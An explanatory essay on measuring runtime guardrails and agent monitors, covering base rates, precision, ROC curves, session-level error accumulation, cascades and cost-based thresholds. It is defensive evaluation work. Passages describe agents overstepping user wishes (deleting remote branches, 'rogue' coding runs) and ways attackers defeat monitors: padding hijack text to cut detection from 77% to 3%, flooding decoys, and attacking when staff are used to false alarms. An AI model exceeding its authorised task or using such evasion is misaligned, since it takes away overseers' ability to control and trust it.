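# Validating runtime guardrails for AI systems: base rates, false-alarm costs and test sets

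## What runtime guardrails do and how their errors are counted

A runtime guardrail is a filter or monitor that inspects an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions while the system runs, and blocks or flags some of them. Developers put guardrails around large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and around agents, which are language models that can also run commands, edit files and browse the web. These models have had safety training and refuse many harmful requests by themselves. The guardrail is separate from the model and can be a set of rules, a trained classifier or a second language model. A developer can add, retune or remove it without retraining the model it guards.

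Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, survey guardrails against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. They point out that an attack succeeds only if the guardrail lets it through and the model then produces something harmful, so they report the share of attacks that pass the guardrail separately from the share that end in harmful output. If a guardrail misses 20% of attacks and the model refuses half of those, 10% succeed. A guardrail that catches only attacks the model would have refused anyway may stop many of them without preventing any harm.

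### Where guardrails sit and what an alarm does

An input guardrail checks input before it reaches the model, and that input often includes more than what the user typed. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the company's checks also cover files, web search results and stored memory, so an attached document can set off an alarm. An output guardrail checks the model's answer before the user sees it. Some guardrails check the model's internal activity while it generates the answer. With agents, a guardrail can also intervene just before an action takes effect. *guardscope* (2026), a study of which agent actions such controls check, also describes tools that check a whole sequence of actions against rules taken from policy documents. A monitor is a guardrail that observes what a system does and raises alarms or stops actions.

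An alarm is a single decision to flag or block. The system around the guardrail determines what happens next, and the simplest response is to block. Someone who asks Claude Opus 5.5 to repeat its internal reasoning verbatim gets no answer, because Anthropic treats such requests as attempts to extract that reasoning. A milder response is to reroute the request to another model. If a user asks Opus 5.5 a virology question that could be used for good or harm, the less capable Opus 5 answers it, and the user sees a notice that the model has changed.

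An alarm can also make an agent try a different approach. In the "auto mode" of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a classifier approves or denies commands in the user's place. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked the agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a project). The agent then tried to delete branches on the remote server. Auto mode would block that command and send the agent the reason, with a request to find a safer way. After three denials in a row, or 20 in one session, the agent has to stop and the user decides.

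Other alarms go to a human reviewer. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated systems that flag conversations or accounts for possible violence, and trained staff who then read the flagged material in context. The staff may dismiss the alarm, ban the user or escalate the case, and OpenAI notifies the police when a threat to others looks imminent and credible.

A false alarm delays an agent by a few seconds in one of these systems and exposes a private conversation to a stranger in another. Two guardrails with the same error rates can therefore differ greatly in how much harm their errors cause.

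### From a score to four outcomes

Many guardrails give each case a score, say from 0 for surely harmless to 1 for surely harmful. The threshold is the score above which the guardrail raises an alarm. Suppose a developer tests a guardrail on 1,000 requests, 100 of them harmful and 900 harmless, with the threshold at 0.5. Every request then falls into one of four cells:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
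|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

All the usual error measures come from these counts.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate, or prevalence | share of all cases that are really harmful | 100 / 1,000 = 10% |
| Detection rate, recall or true-positive rate | share of harmful cases that raise an alarm | 80 / 100 = 80% |
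| Miss rate, or false-negative rate | share of harmful cases that raise no alarm | 20 / 100 = 20% |
| False-positive rate | share of harmless cases that raise an alarm | 45 / 900 = 5% |
| Precision | share of alarms that are right | 80 / 125 = 64% |
| Accuracy | share of all decisions that are right | 935 / 1,000 = 93.5% |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and detection rate | 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80) = 71% |

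The 93.5% accuracy is only 3.5 percentage points above the 90% that a guardrail would score on the same requests if it never raised an alarm. F1 avoids this problem by leaving out the 855 harmless requests that passed. But it weights precision and detection equally, which an operator may have no reason to do. Precision depends on the base rate as well as on the guardrail, and it drops sharply when harm is rare.

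Someone running the guardrail on live traffic sees only the bottom row of the first table, 125 alarms and 875 passes. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a guardrail for agents in production, states that allow and block rates are not error rates. To calculate error rates, someone has to determine which cases were harmful.

Some guardrails return a label instead of a score, so the threshold depends on which labels people count as unsafe. Qwen Guard, an open model from Alibaba, labels content "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial". In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) found that counting "controversial" as unsafe, with no change to the model, raised its detection rate from 47% to 84% and cut its precision from 89% to 69%.

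### The ROC curve and the area under it

Moving the threshold in the example changes both rates. At 0.9, the guardrail raises alarms on 40 of the harmful requests and 9 of the harmless ones, for a detection rate of 40% and a false-positive rate of 1%. At 0.2, it raises alarms on 95 harmful requests and 180 harmless ones, so the rates rise to 95% and 20%. Each pair of rates is called an operating point. A developer who wants a particular false-positive rate can score a batch of harmless examples, called a calibration set, and set the threshold so that only that share of them scores above it.

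The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these pairs, with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical axis. It runs from the bottom left, where the guardrail never raises an alarm, to the top right, where it always does. Random guessing produces a diagonal line between these corners, while a good guardrail's curve bows towards the top left, where detection is high and false alarms are few.

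AUROC is the area under this curve. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers*, a medical review, interprets it equivalently as the average detection rate over all possible false-positive rates or, more intuitively, as the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Joining the example's points with straight lines gives an area of about 0.94, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. The 100 harmful and 900 harmless requests form 90,000 possible harmful-harmless pairs, and the harmful request scores higher in roughly 84,000 of them.

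AUROC measures ranking without reference to any threshold. This makes it convenient for comparing guardrails but awkward for choosing one, since an operator has to run the guardrail at some threshold. In the example, more than four fifths of the area comes from false-positive rates above 20%, where the guardrail would stop more than one harmless request in five. A second guardrail that detected 15% of harmful requests at a 1% false-positive rate, 70% at 5% and 99% at 20% would also have an AUROC of 0.94. At the 1% setting, though, it would catch 15 of the 100 harmful requests, while the first guardrail would catch 40.

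Auto mode shows two operating points in a working product. Its first stage is a quick yes-or-no check, told to block when in doubt, and its second stage reasons at more length about the actions the first one flags. In Anthropic's tests, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of a small set of real actions that had overstepped the user's wishes. Both stages together blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions and missed 17% of the overstepping ones. A second stage that can only cancel alarms will lower the false-positive rate but also cancel some correct alarms.

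### Per message, per session, per user

Each of these rates depends on what the tester counts as one case. In the example, each request was a case. Counting by agent action, session or user account instead would change the numbers. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a paper on monitors that read an agent's internal activity, works through the simplest case, in which the false-positive rate is 5% per decision and errors are independent. A harmless task with n decisions then sets off at least one alarm with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 23% for five decisions, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty.

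Real errors are seldom independent. With ten decisions per task and the same 5% false-alarm rate, the share of harmless tasks with at least one false alarm could range from 5%, if a few odd tasks trip the guardrail at every step, to 50%, if no task trips it more than once. Testers can't find the true share by collecting more data on single decisions, so they have to count tasks. If errors were independent, auto mode's 0.4% rate would give about a one-in-three chance of at least one wrong denial over 100 tool calls. Anthropic concedes that this would be a serious problem if each false alarm ended the session, and relies on the retry to limit the disruption.

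Longer units also inflate detection rates. *DreamGuard* (2026), which presents another guardrail for agents, counts a harmful run as caught if any step in it triggers an intervention before the run ends. It applies the same rule to harmless runs, which is fair, but a device that raised alarms at random on 5% of steps would still be credited with catching 64% of harmful runs of twenty steps, mostly through alarms unrelated to the harm. If the harmless runs in the test were shorter, the device would flag fewer of them and so appear to distinguish harmful runs from harmless ones.

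OpenAI observes that one message may seem harmless while the pattern across a long conversation does not. A test set of single messages cannot contain such a case. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have Claude assess the safety of each conversation right after it responds. At a 1% false-positive rate, this flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful. The 78% is measured against the stronger classifier's flags, so harmful conversations that both miss are not counted.

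Decisions about accounts usually rest on several alarms. According to OpenAI's developer page *Safety checks*, an organisation whose requests repeatedly reach high risk levels gets an error and a warning email, and loses access to GPT-5 if such requests continue, usually after seven days. Waiting for repeated alarms protects harmless users. If each of their requests had an independent 5% chance of raising a false alarm, 40% of them would trigger at least one alarm in ten requests, but only about 1% would trigger three or more. Waiting also lets a harmful user make several attempts before the provider restricts access.

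### When a test finds no failures

Testers often report that a guardrail failed zero times. This is stronger evidence of a low failure rate when there are more trials. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the largest failure rate reasonably compatible with zero failures. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives this formula for small medical trials. For n above about 30, the result is very close to 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this shortcut to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths.

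If none of 100 test attacks succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is about 3%. With 1,000 attacks and no successes, it is about 0.3%. A guardrail that lets through 3% of attacks would still block all 100 attacks in about one test in twenty. The standard formula for error bars doesn't work here because it gives a margin of zero when there are no failures.

The rule requires independent trials, and repeated runs of one scenario are not independent. Suppose a tester sends the same attack to a guardrail 1,000 times and the guardrail stops it every time. This is good evidence about that attack, but it counts as only one trial for estimating how the guardrail handles attacks with other wording or goals. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, describes a sliding scale for groups of related questions. If the results within a group are perfectly correlated, the whole group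 counts as one observation, and if they are uncorrelated, each question counts in full.

Whether attempts or tasks are treated as independent can make a large difference to the bound on errors. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) re-ran coding agents' solutions under tighter restrictions, and none lost a passing verdict. If the solutions at issue were independent, the upper bound on the rate of such losses was 4.95%. But they came from only 25 tasks, and if only the tasks were independent, the upper bound on the share of tasks affected was 11.29%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found the same difficulty in AI developers' own reports. One OpenAI result concerned repeated runs of a single task, and an Anthropic figure counted tasks with up to 30 attempts at each. If a report gives "0%" without a denominator, the count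 may not even have been zero, since 4 failures in 1,000 also round to 0%.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) argues that a safety claim can be no sounder than the evaluation behind it. Two guardrails can have the same reported detection rate of 95% and false-positive rate of 1% but perform very differently in use. One might reduce harm without interrupting too much legitimate work. The other might detect only attacks that resemble its test set, frequently interrupt programmers and nurses making legitimate requests, and mostly block requests the model would have refused anyway. Which observations would distinguish the two?

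## Base-rate arithmetic: how often an alarm is right when harm is rare

The guardrail in the earlier example had a precision of 64% on a test set in which one request in ten was harmful. If it kept the same 80% detection rate and 5% false-positive rate on traffic in which one request in 1,000 was harmful, only about 1.6% of its alarms would be right.

### Precision from Bayes' rule

Write π for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false-positive rate. Out of N cases, Nπ are harmful, and the guardrail raises an alarm on Nπd of them. The other N(1 − π) are harmless, and it raises an alarm on N(1 − π)f of those. Dividing the right alarms by all alarms cancels N:

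precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

This is Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of an alarm given harm into the probability of harm given an alarm.

If 1 in 10,000 requests is harmful, a million requests include 100 harmful ones. A guardrail that detects 95% of harmful requests and has a 1% false-positive rate catches 95 of them, but it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless requests. Its precision is therefore 95 / 10,094, or about 0.9%. Perfect detection would raise precision only to 100 / 10,099, or about 1%.

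For half the alarms to be right, there must be as many correct alarms as false ones, so πd = (1 − π)f. Solving for the false-alarm rate f gives 0.0001 × 0.95 / 0.9999, or about 0.0095%. That is one false alarm in roughly 10,500 harmless requests, about a hundredth of the guardrail's actual rate. The table shows the result for other base rates, always with 95% detection.

| Base rate | Precision at f = 1% | Precision at f = 0.1% | f needed for 50% precision |
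|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 99% | 10.6% |
| 1% | 49% | 91% | 0.96% |
| 0.1% | 8.7% | 49% | 0.095% |
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 8.7% | 0.0095% |

The same rule is simpler in odds. An alarm multiplies the odds of harm by d/f, which here is 95, so odds of 1 to 9,999 become about 1 to 105. Since d/f does not involve the base rate, the guardrail with the higher ratio has the higher precision at every base rate. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that look for faulty citations, reports that its ranking of the tools carries over to any base rate but their precision does not. With 2% of citations faulty, GPT-5.1's alarms would be right only 4% of the time. A benchmark can therefore identify the more precise of two guardrails without showing whether either is precise enough to use. The ranking also holds only if both error rates stay the same on live traffic.

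### Intrusion detection, 2000 to 2022

The argument is much older than language models. Axelsson applied it in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) to programs that search computer logs for signs of a break-in. His opening example is a disease that affects 1 in 10,000 people and a test that is right for 99% of the sick and 99% of the healthy. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. People tend to guess far higher because they neglect how rare the disease is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

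Axelsson then imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations. Its logs record 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions, a base rate of 0.002%. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, it would need a false-positive rate of about 0.001% for two thirds of its alarms to be right. With a more realistic detection rate of 70%, precision at that false-positive rate would be 58%. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the site would get about 100 false alarms a day and at most two right ones, a precision of 2%. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit a detector's usefulness more than missed intrusions do. Several detectors with published results had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times too high, though the best came close to what he required.

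Two of his inputs were assumptions. He described the base rate as subjective and called for measurements. He also assumed that a security officer would stop trusting a detector if half its alarms were false. There were no experiments on this in computer security, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. He added that proving that detectors could never meet his standard would take just as much work.

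*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) applies this arithmetic to recorded traffic volumes. A network that received 2.5 terabytes a day in 2011 handled about 120 million packets an hour. If a detector wrongly flags 0.37% of them, which Erbacher considers typical or even optimistic, it raises about 443,000 false alarms an hour. An analyst can check about 12 an hour, so the site would need some 37,000 analysts on every shift. This figure is better read as evidence that checking every alarm is impractical than as a staffing estimate, because it assumes that someone examines each flagged packet separately. Erbacher grants that counting by session would make the problem less severe.

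Erbacher also found that researchers use "false alarm rate" for several quantities, including the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are false and even the miss rate. When harm is rare, a false alarm rate of 1% can therefore mean that 99% of alarms are right or, as in the worked example, that fewer than 1% are.

Stamp (2022), in *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning*, describes a detector for malicious use of ordinary Windows programs. Stamp reports average precision and detection rates above 99% in testing, but the detector raised far more false alarms than expected on a live stream of commands from client machines. Stamp attributes this to the base rate and recommends filtering the alarms before they reach an analyst. The live commands could also have been harder to classify than the test commands, but Stamp gives no live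 counts that would separate the two causes.

### How rare harm is in AI traffic

The worked example's rate of 1 in 10,000 is close to a real figure. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether monitors can predict an agent's misconduct from its early steps, takes a much higher base rate, 8%, as realistic. It cites the ToxicChat and WildChat datasets as evidence that roughly this share of user queries to deployed chatbots is malicious.

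| Source | What counts as a case | Share of messages or queries | Share of weekly users |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | possible signs of psychosis- or mania-related emergencies | 0.01% | 0.07% |
| OpenAI | signs of suicidal thoughts or intent (for users, explicit signs of planning or intent only) | 0.05% | 0.15% |
| OpenAI | potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.03% | 0.15% |
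| *PreAct-Bench* | malicious user queries | about 8% | not given |

The guardrail with 95% detection and 1% false positives would have a precision of 89% at the highest of these base rates and 0.9% at the lowest. Much of the gap arises because the sources count different things. "Malicious" covers many kinds of request, while OpenAI's categories are narrow and concern people at risk more than people doing harm. The rate also depends on whether a source counts users or messages. Because users send many messages, the share of users with at least one sign of psychosis or mania is seven times the share of messages that show one.

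OpenAI describes these estimates as initial and warns that small differences in method can change them considerably. False alarms can inflate any estimate based on alarm counts. If OpenAI's detection system wrongly flagged just 0.01% of ordinary messages, a true rate of 0.01% would look like 0.02%.

None of these figures measures how often an agent misbehaves. *PreAct-Bench* acknowledges this and uses the 8% only as the closest available proxy. It calculates that, at that rate, a detector that correctly classifies 90% of malicious queries and 90% of benign ones has a precision of about 44%. In the paper's tests, Google's Gemma 3 27B missed 14% of the unethical runs and had a projected precision of 35%. GPT-5.4 missed 31% but had a precision of 100%, which implies that it raised no false alarms. By the 3/n rule, a detector that raised no false alarms in 1,000 harmless runs could still have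 a false-positive rate of 0.3%. If one run in 1,000 were unethical, GPT-5.4's precision could then be as low as 19%.

### Testing a realistic base rate: StepShield

Most evaluations of agent monitors use test sets in which harm is far more common than this. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and that none varied that share. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports precision of 97% to 99% for a detector of failed agent runs, but 87% of the runs in its test had failed, so flagging every run would have given 87% precision. The paper warns that most flags would be false alarms at realistic failure rates.

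*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) makes a more serious attempt at realism. Its test set contains 7,935 coding-agent runs, of which 639 (8.1%) are "rogue", meaning that the agent departs from its authorised task in a way that causes or risks harm. The best overall monitor, which uses the language model GPT-4.1-mini to judge each step, detects 95.4% of rogue runs with a false-positive rate of 5.6%. At the 8.1% base rate, its precision is 60%, which the paper presents as evidence that the monitor would be useful in practice.

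The calculation is correct, but the base rate is a choice. Felicia and colleagues call 8.1% conservative because other sources report higher failure rates: 24% in ToolEmu, 62% to 82% in AgentHarm and one failure in three in an industry report. ToolEmu and AgentHarm are benchmarks that set out to expose unsafe behaviour, and an ordinary failure need not be rogue. Neither kind of figure reveals how often a coding agent goes rogue in a normal working week. Here is the same monitor at other base rates:

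| Share of runs that are rogue | Precision | False alarms per right alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 8.1% | 60% | 0.7 |
| 1% | 15% | 6 |
| 0.1% | 1.7% | 59 |
| 0.01% | 0.17% | 587 |

If one run in 1,000 is rogue, keeping precision at 60% would require a false-positive rate of about 0.06%, nearly 90 times lower than the measured 5.6%. The test had too few clean runs to establish a rate that low. Six of the 108 raised an alarm, and even zero alarms would have left an upper bound of nearly 3% on the false-positive rate. Another model, OpenAI's o4-mini, raised one false alarm on the same runs. The 95% confidence interval for its false-positive rate runs from about 0.02% to 5%, so at a 0.1% base rate its precision could be anywhere from under 2% to nearly 80%.

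The choice of harmless runs adds another uncertainty. On a larger set of 639 clean runs, GPT-4.1-mini had a false-positive rate of 36.4% and a detection rate of 62%, which would put precision at 13% even at the 8.1% base rate. Felicia and colleagues consider those clean runs artificially hard and prefer the smaller set. But both sets consist of clean versions of tasks that also have a rogue version, whereas most of the 7,935 runs are harmless and were generated independently. The false-positive rate on ordinary coding work could well be lower than 5.6%. Because the 60% figure combines a base rate from one population with a false-positive rate from another, it is weak evidence about precision in use and could be too high or too low.

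Abbasi and colleagues ran AlignmentCheck, a monitor prompt released with Meta's LlamaFirewall, on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and projected its precision if 2% of runs were attacks. Precision was 32% with the error rates from the AgentDojo benchmark and 5% with those from AgentDrift. The gap came mainly from false alarms, since the monitor detected attacks at nearly the same rate in both benchmarks but flagged 4% of harmless runs in AgentDojo and 31% in AgentDrift.

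### How errors add up over a session

Auto mode's false-positive rate is 0.4% per action. If actions are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is one in three over 100 actions and 98% over 1,000 actions, which would produce four false alarms on average. To limit false alarms to 1% of 100-action sessions, an operator would need a rate of about 0.01% per action.

Run length also affects StepShield's 60% precision. The runs in its dataset average about 13 steps, so a 5.6% false-positive rate per run implies about 0.45% per step if false alarms are independent across steps. On 100-step runs, the same monitor would flag about 36% of harmless runs, and its precision at the 8.1% base rate would drop to about 19%.

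Assuming that errors are independent gives a pessimistic estimate of how many flagged sessions are harmful. Suppose that each session has 100 actions and that one session in 1,000 contains a single harmful action, which the monitor catches 95% of the time. With a false-positive rate of 0.4% per action and independent errors, about 33,000 of every 100,000 sessions raise a false alarm, and only 0.3% of flagged sessions are harmful. If the same number of false alarms came in bunches of ten, because some unusual sessions kept triggering the monitor, about 4,000 sessions would be affected and precision would be 2.3%. Bunching helps operators who review whole sessions, but it doesn't help the few users whose sessions trigger repeated false alarms.

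### Cascades

Because precision depends so heavily on the base rate, one remedy is to raise the base rate before running the check that uses more compute. A cascade does this with a first stage that uses little compute and has a low threshold for flagging, followed by a second stage that examines only what the first has flagged. Auto mode's two-stage classifier is one example.

In the earlier example, 100 of a million requests are harmful. A first stage that flags 98% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones sends 98 harmful and 49,995 harmless requests to the second stage. The base rate there is about 0.2%, twenty times higher than in the original traffic. If the second stage is the earlier guardrail, with 95% detection and a 1% false-positive rate, it raises 93 correct alarms and 500 false ones. Compared with using that guardrail alone, precision rises from 0.9% to 16%, two more harmful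 requests are missed, and the guardrail processes only 5% of the traffic.

That workload depends almost entirely on how many harmless cases the first stage flags. In the cascade that Felicia and colleagues tested, the share of steps sent to the language model rose only from 25.1% to 26.9% as the share of rogue runs increased from 1% to 20%.

The gain in precision depends on the second stage still having a 1% false-positive rate on the harmless requests it receives. That rate may be higher because the first stage has already flagged these requests, and both stages may well flag a chemistry teacher's question about explosives. If the second stage wrongly flags 5% of the harmless requests it receives, there are 2,500 false alarms and precision is 3.6%. In the worst case, the first stage passes on all 9,999 harmless requests that the second stage would flag in the full traffic. Precision is then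 0.9% again, and the cascade saves computation without making alarms more reliable.

Two detectors' false alarms are likely to be somewhat correlated whenever some harmless cases are harder than others. One of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained flagged 12% of ordinary benign runs but 39% of "hard negatives", harmless runs that are difficult to tell from attacks. Hard negatives made up 27% of the harmless runs in the test, so the overall false-positive rate was 19%. They made up 55% of the harmless runs that the detector flagged. A second detector with the same weaknesses would wrongly flag 27% of those flagged runs, even if the two detectors made independent errors within each group. Two other detectors in the study also flagged hard negatives more often than ordinary benign runs. To find out what a cascade gains, testers therefore need to measure the second stage on harmless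 cases that the first has flagged, or test the two stages together.

A combination of detectors can perform worse than one of its components alone. Felicia and colleagues first checked runs against 847 text patterns and sent only the uncertain cases to their language-model judge. The combination flagged 44% of clean runs and caught 76% of rogue ones, compared with 6% and 95% for the judge alone. The patterns alone flagged 78% of clean runs, and the judge could not correct their confident mistakes because it never received those cases. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) found a similar loss from using a learned rule to combine detectors of AI-generated images. When 1% of images were synthetic, the ensemble's precision was 13%, compared with 57% for one of its components alone, because the ensemble's false-positive rate was more than nine times as high.

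### Limits of the argument

A monitor with low precision can still be useful. In the first worked example, a reviewer who reads the 10,094 flagged requests finds 95 of the 100 harmful ones. Finding as many by reading requests at random would take 950,000 readings. Whether 106 readings per find is worthwhile depends on how much a reading costs and how much harm a missed case does. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* observes that acting on every alarm is expensive when intruders are rare and that ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies" as an alternative.

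Attackers partly control the base rate. If someone sends 10,000 additional harmful requests during the period that produced the original million requests, the base rate rises to about 1% and precision to 49%, provided the guardrail detects the new requests at the same rate as the old ones. An alarm during such a campaign deserves much more attention than the long-run average suggests. Attackers can also lower precision by sending decoys, which are harmless requests written to trip the guardrail. Ten thousand decoys that trip it would double the number of false alarms and halve the original precision to about 0.5%. Axelsson mentions old security lore that intruders should try to get past an alarm during a building's normal operation, when the staff are used to false alarms.

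Attackers can also lower the detection rate. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters of padding to the text an attacker uses to hijack an agent, one detector caught 3% of attacks instead of 77%, while its false-positive rate on harmless runs stayed at 19%. They did not check whether the padded attacks would still work. If the attacks still worked and 2% of runs were attacks, only about 0.35% of the detector's alarms would be right, and a flagged run would be less likely to be an attack than a run picked at random.

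## False-alarm costs: decision theory and experiments with people

Reading 106 flagged requests to find one harmful one is worthwhile if the harm is a planned attack, but mostly a waste of time if it is a rude joke. An operator who can say how many false alarms are as bad as one miss can use that number to set a threshold.

### The threshold rule

Write C_FP for the cost of a false alarm and C_FN for the cost of a miss, and suppose that right decisions cost nothing. If a request is harmful with probability p, an alarm costs (1 − p)C_FP on average and letting the request pass costs pC_FN. The alarm is cheaper when pC_FN exceeds (1 − p)C_FP, which rearranges to

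p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the guardrail should raise an alarm when harm is more likely than not. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, it should raise an alarm whenever the probability of harm is above 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. *Decision curve analysis revisited*, a medical statistics paper, derives the same rule for a doctor who weighs the loss from treating a healthy person against the benefit of treating a sick one. It adds that the ratio of loss to benefit is typically subjective and varies between clinicians and between patients.

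The rule needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that a fifth of the requests given a 20% probability of harm are harmful. A score that is calibrated on a test set will usually be too high on live traffic, where harm is rarer. Suppose a guardrail gives a request a 50% probability of harm on a test set in which 10% of requests are harmful. The evidence has multiplied the odds of harm by nine, from 1:9 to 1:1. If only 1 in 10,000 live requests is harmful, the same evidence raises the odds from 1:9,999 to about 1:1,111, a probability of 0.09%. Even if a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should let that request through.

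### The matching slope on the ROC curve

An operator can also choose a threshold without probabilities, by working from the ROC curve. With base rate π, detection rate d and false-positive rate f, the average cost per case is

(1 − π)f × C_FP + π(1 − d) × C_FN

Lowering the threshold raises both f and d. It pays as long as the misses it prevents are worth more than the false alarms it adds, so the best operating point is where the slope of the curve has fallen to

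slope = (1 − π)/π × C_FP/C_FN

The rarer the harm, the steeper this slope, and the further the best point moves towards the bottom left of the curve, where alarms are few. The guardrail in the earlier example had three operating points: 40% detection at a 1% false-positive rate, 80% at 5% and 95% at 20%. Moving from no alarms to the first point gains 40 points of detection per point of false positives. The next move gains 10 per point, the one after that gains 1, and going on to flag everything gains only a sixteenth. Comparing these gains with the required slope gives the cheapest setting:

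| Base rate | A miss costs 5 false alarms | A miss costs 50 | A miss costs 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% detection, 5% false positives | 95%, 20% | flag everything |
| 1% | 40%, 1% | 80%, 5% | 95%, 20% |
| 0.1% | never alarm | 40%, 1% | 80%, 5% |
| 0.01% | never alarm | never alarm | 40%, 1% |

A tenfold fall in the base rate changes the answer about as much as a tenfold fall in the cost of a miss. The guardrail's AUROC is 0.94 in every cell, including those where the operator should switch it off.

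### Intrusion detectors at a cost ratio of 500

Gaffney and Ulvila applied this reasoning to intrusion detectors in 2001. Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, restate the method and extend it to pairs of detectors. Their administrator may also overrule the detector, by ignoring an alarm or by responding when there is none. With C for the cost ratio C_FN/C_FP and costs measured in false alarms, the expected cost per session is

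min{Cπ(1 − d), (1 − π)(1 − f)} + min{Cπd, (1 − π)f}

The first term is the cheaper response to silence and the second is the cheaper response to an alarm.

They analyzed a detector similar to one tested in 1998 for DARPA, the US military's research agency, and assumed that a miss costs as much as 500 false alarms. If fewer than about 1 session in 15 million is an intrusion, the administrator does best to ignore every alarm. If more than 0.71% of sessions are intrusions, treating every session as an intrusion has the lowest expected cost. The DARPA test simulated a day on an air force base's network, with 43 intrusion attempts in 660,000 sessions. That rate, about 0.0065%, is between the two limits. At that rate, the detector's best available setting caught 72% of intrusions with a false-positive rate of 0.015%. Its expected cost was equivalent to 0.009 false alarms per session, compared with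 0.033 without a detector.

That setting would produce about 31 true alarms and 99 false ones a day. Axelsson would have rejected it, since he assumed that a security officer stops trusting a detector if half its alarms are false. By Ulvila and Gaffney's arithmetic, three false alarms per intrusion are well worth accepting at this cost ratio, but only if the administrator checks every alarm equally carefully, even after a hundred in one day.

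The best way to combine detectors also depends on costs. With two independent copies of the same detector, responding only when both raise an alarm has the lowest expected cost if intrusions are rarer than about 2.5 in a million sessions. Above that rate, responding when either raises an alarm has the lowest expected cost. At the DARPA base rate, this cuts the expected cost to under 0.003, less than a third of the cost with one detector. A cascade, which responds only when both stages agree, would therefore have been the wrong design for that network. The saving depends on the detectors making independent errors, which real detectors are unlikely to do.

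### Net benefit

Medical researchers often present the same trade-off as net benefit, a measure that Vickers and Elkin introduced in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). They start from the threshold probability, the probability of disease at which a patient would choose treatment, because it reveals how the patient weighs the two errors. Someone who would accept treatment at a 10% risk is treating one missed illness as being as bad as nine unnecessary treatments. *Development and external validation of multivariable risk models*, a study that predicts nerve pain, gives the formula for n people, with TP true positives, FP false positives and threshold probability p_t:

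net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × p_t/(1 − p_t)

The weight p_t/(1 − p_t) equals C_FP/C_FN, the operator's ratio of false-alarm cost to miss cost, so the formula multiplies false alarms by this ratio before subtracting them from catches. The two baselines are alarming on nothing, which has a net benefit of zero, and alarming on everything, which catches all the harm but also raises every possible false alarm. A guardrail with a lower net benefit than either baseline is not useful at that cost ratio, however high its AUROC.

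The table applies the formula to the guardrail from the base-rate example. It gives net benefit per million requests, expressed in false alarms.

| Policy | Harms caught | False alarms | Net benefit if a miss costs 100 false alarms | Net benefit if a miss costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm on nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Use the guardrail | 95 | 9,999 | −499 | 85,001 |
| Alarm on everything | 100 | 999,900 | −989,900 | −899,900 |

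If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the guardrail is worth as much as one that caught 85 harmful requests and never raised a false alarm. If a miss is only as bad as 100, the operator would be slightly better off without it. The guardrail breaks even when a miss is as bad as about 105 false alarms, which is the number of false alarms per right alarm (9,999/95). By the same rule, if one run in 1,000 were rogue, StepShield's best monitor would be worth having when missing a rogue run is worse than 59 false alarms.

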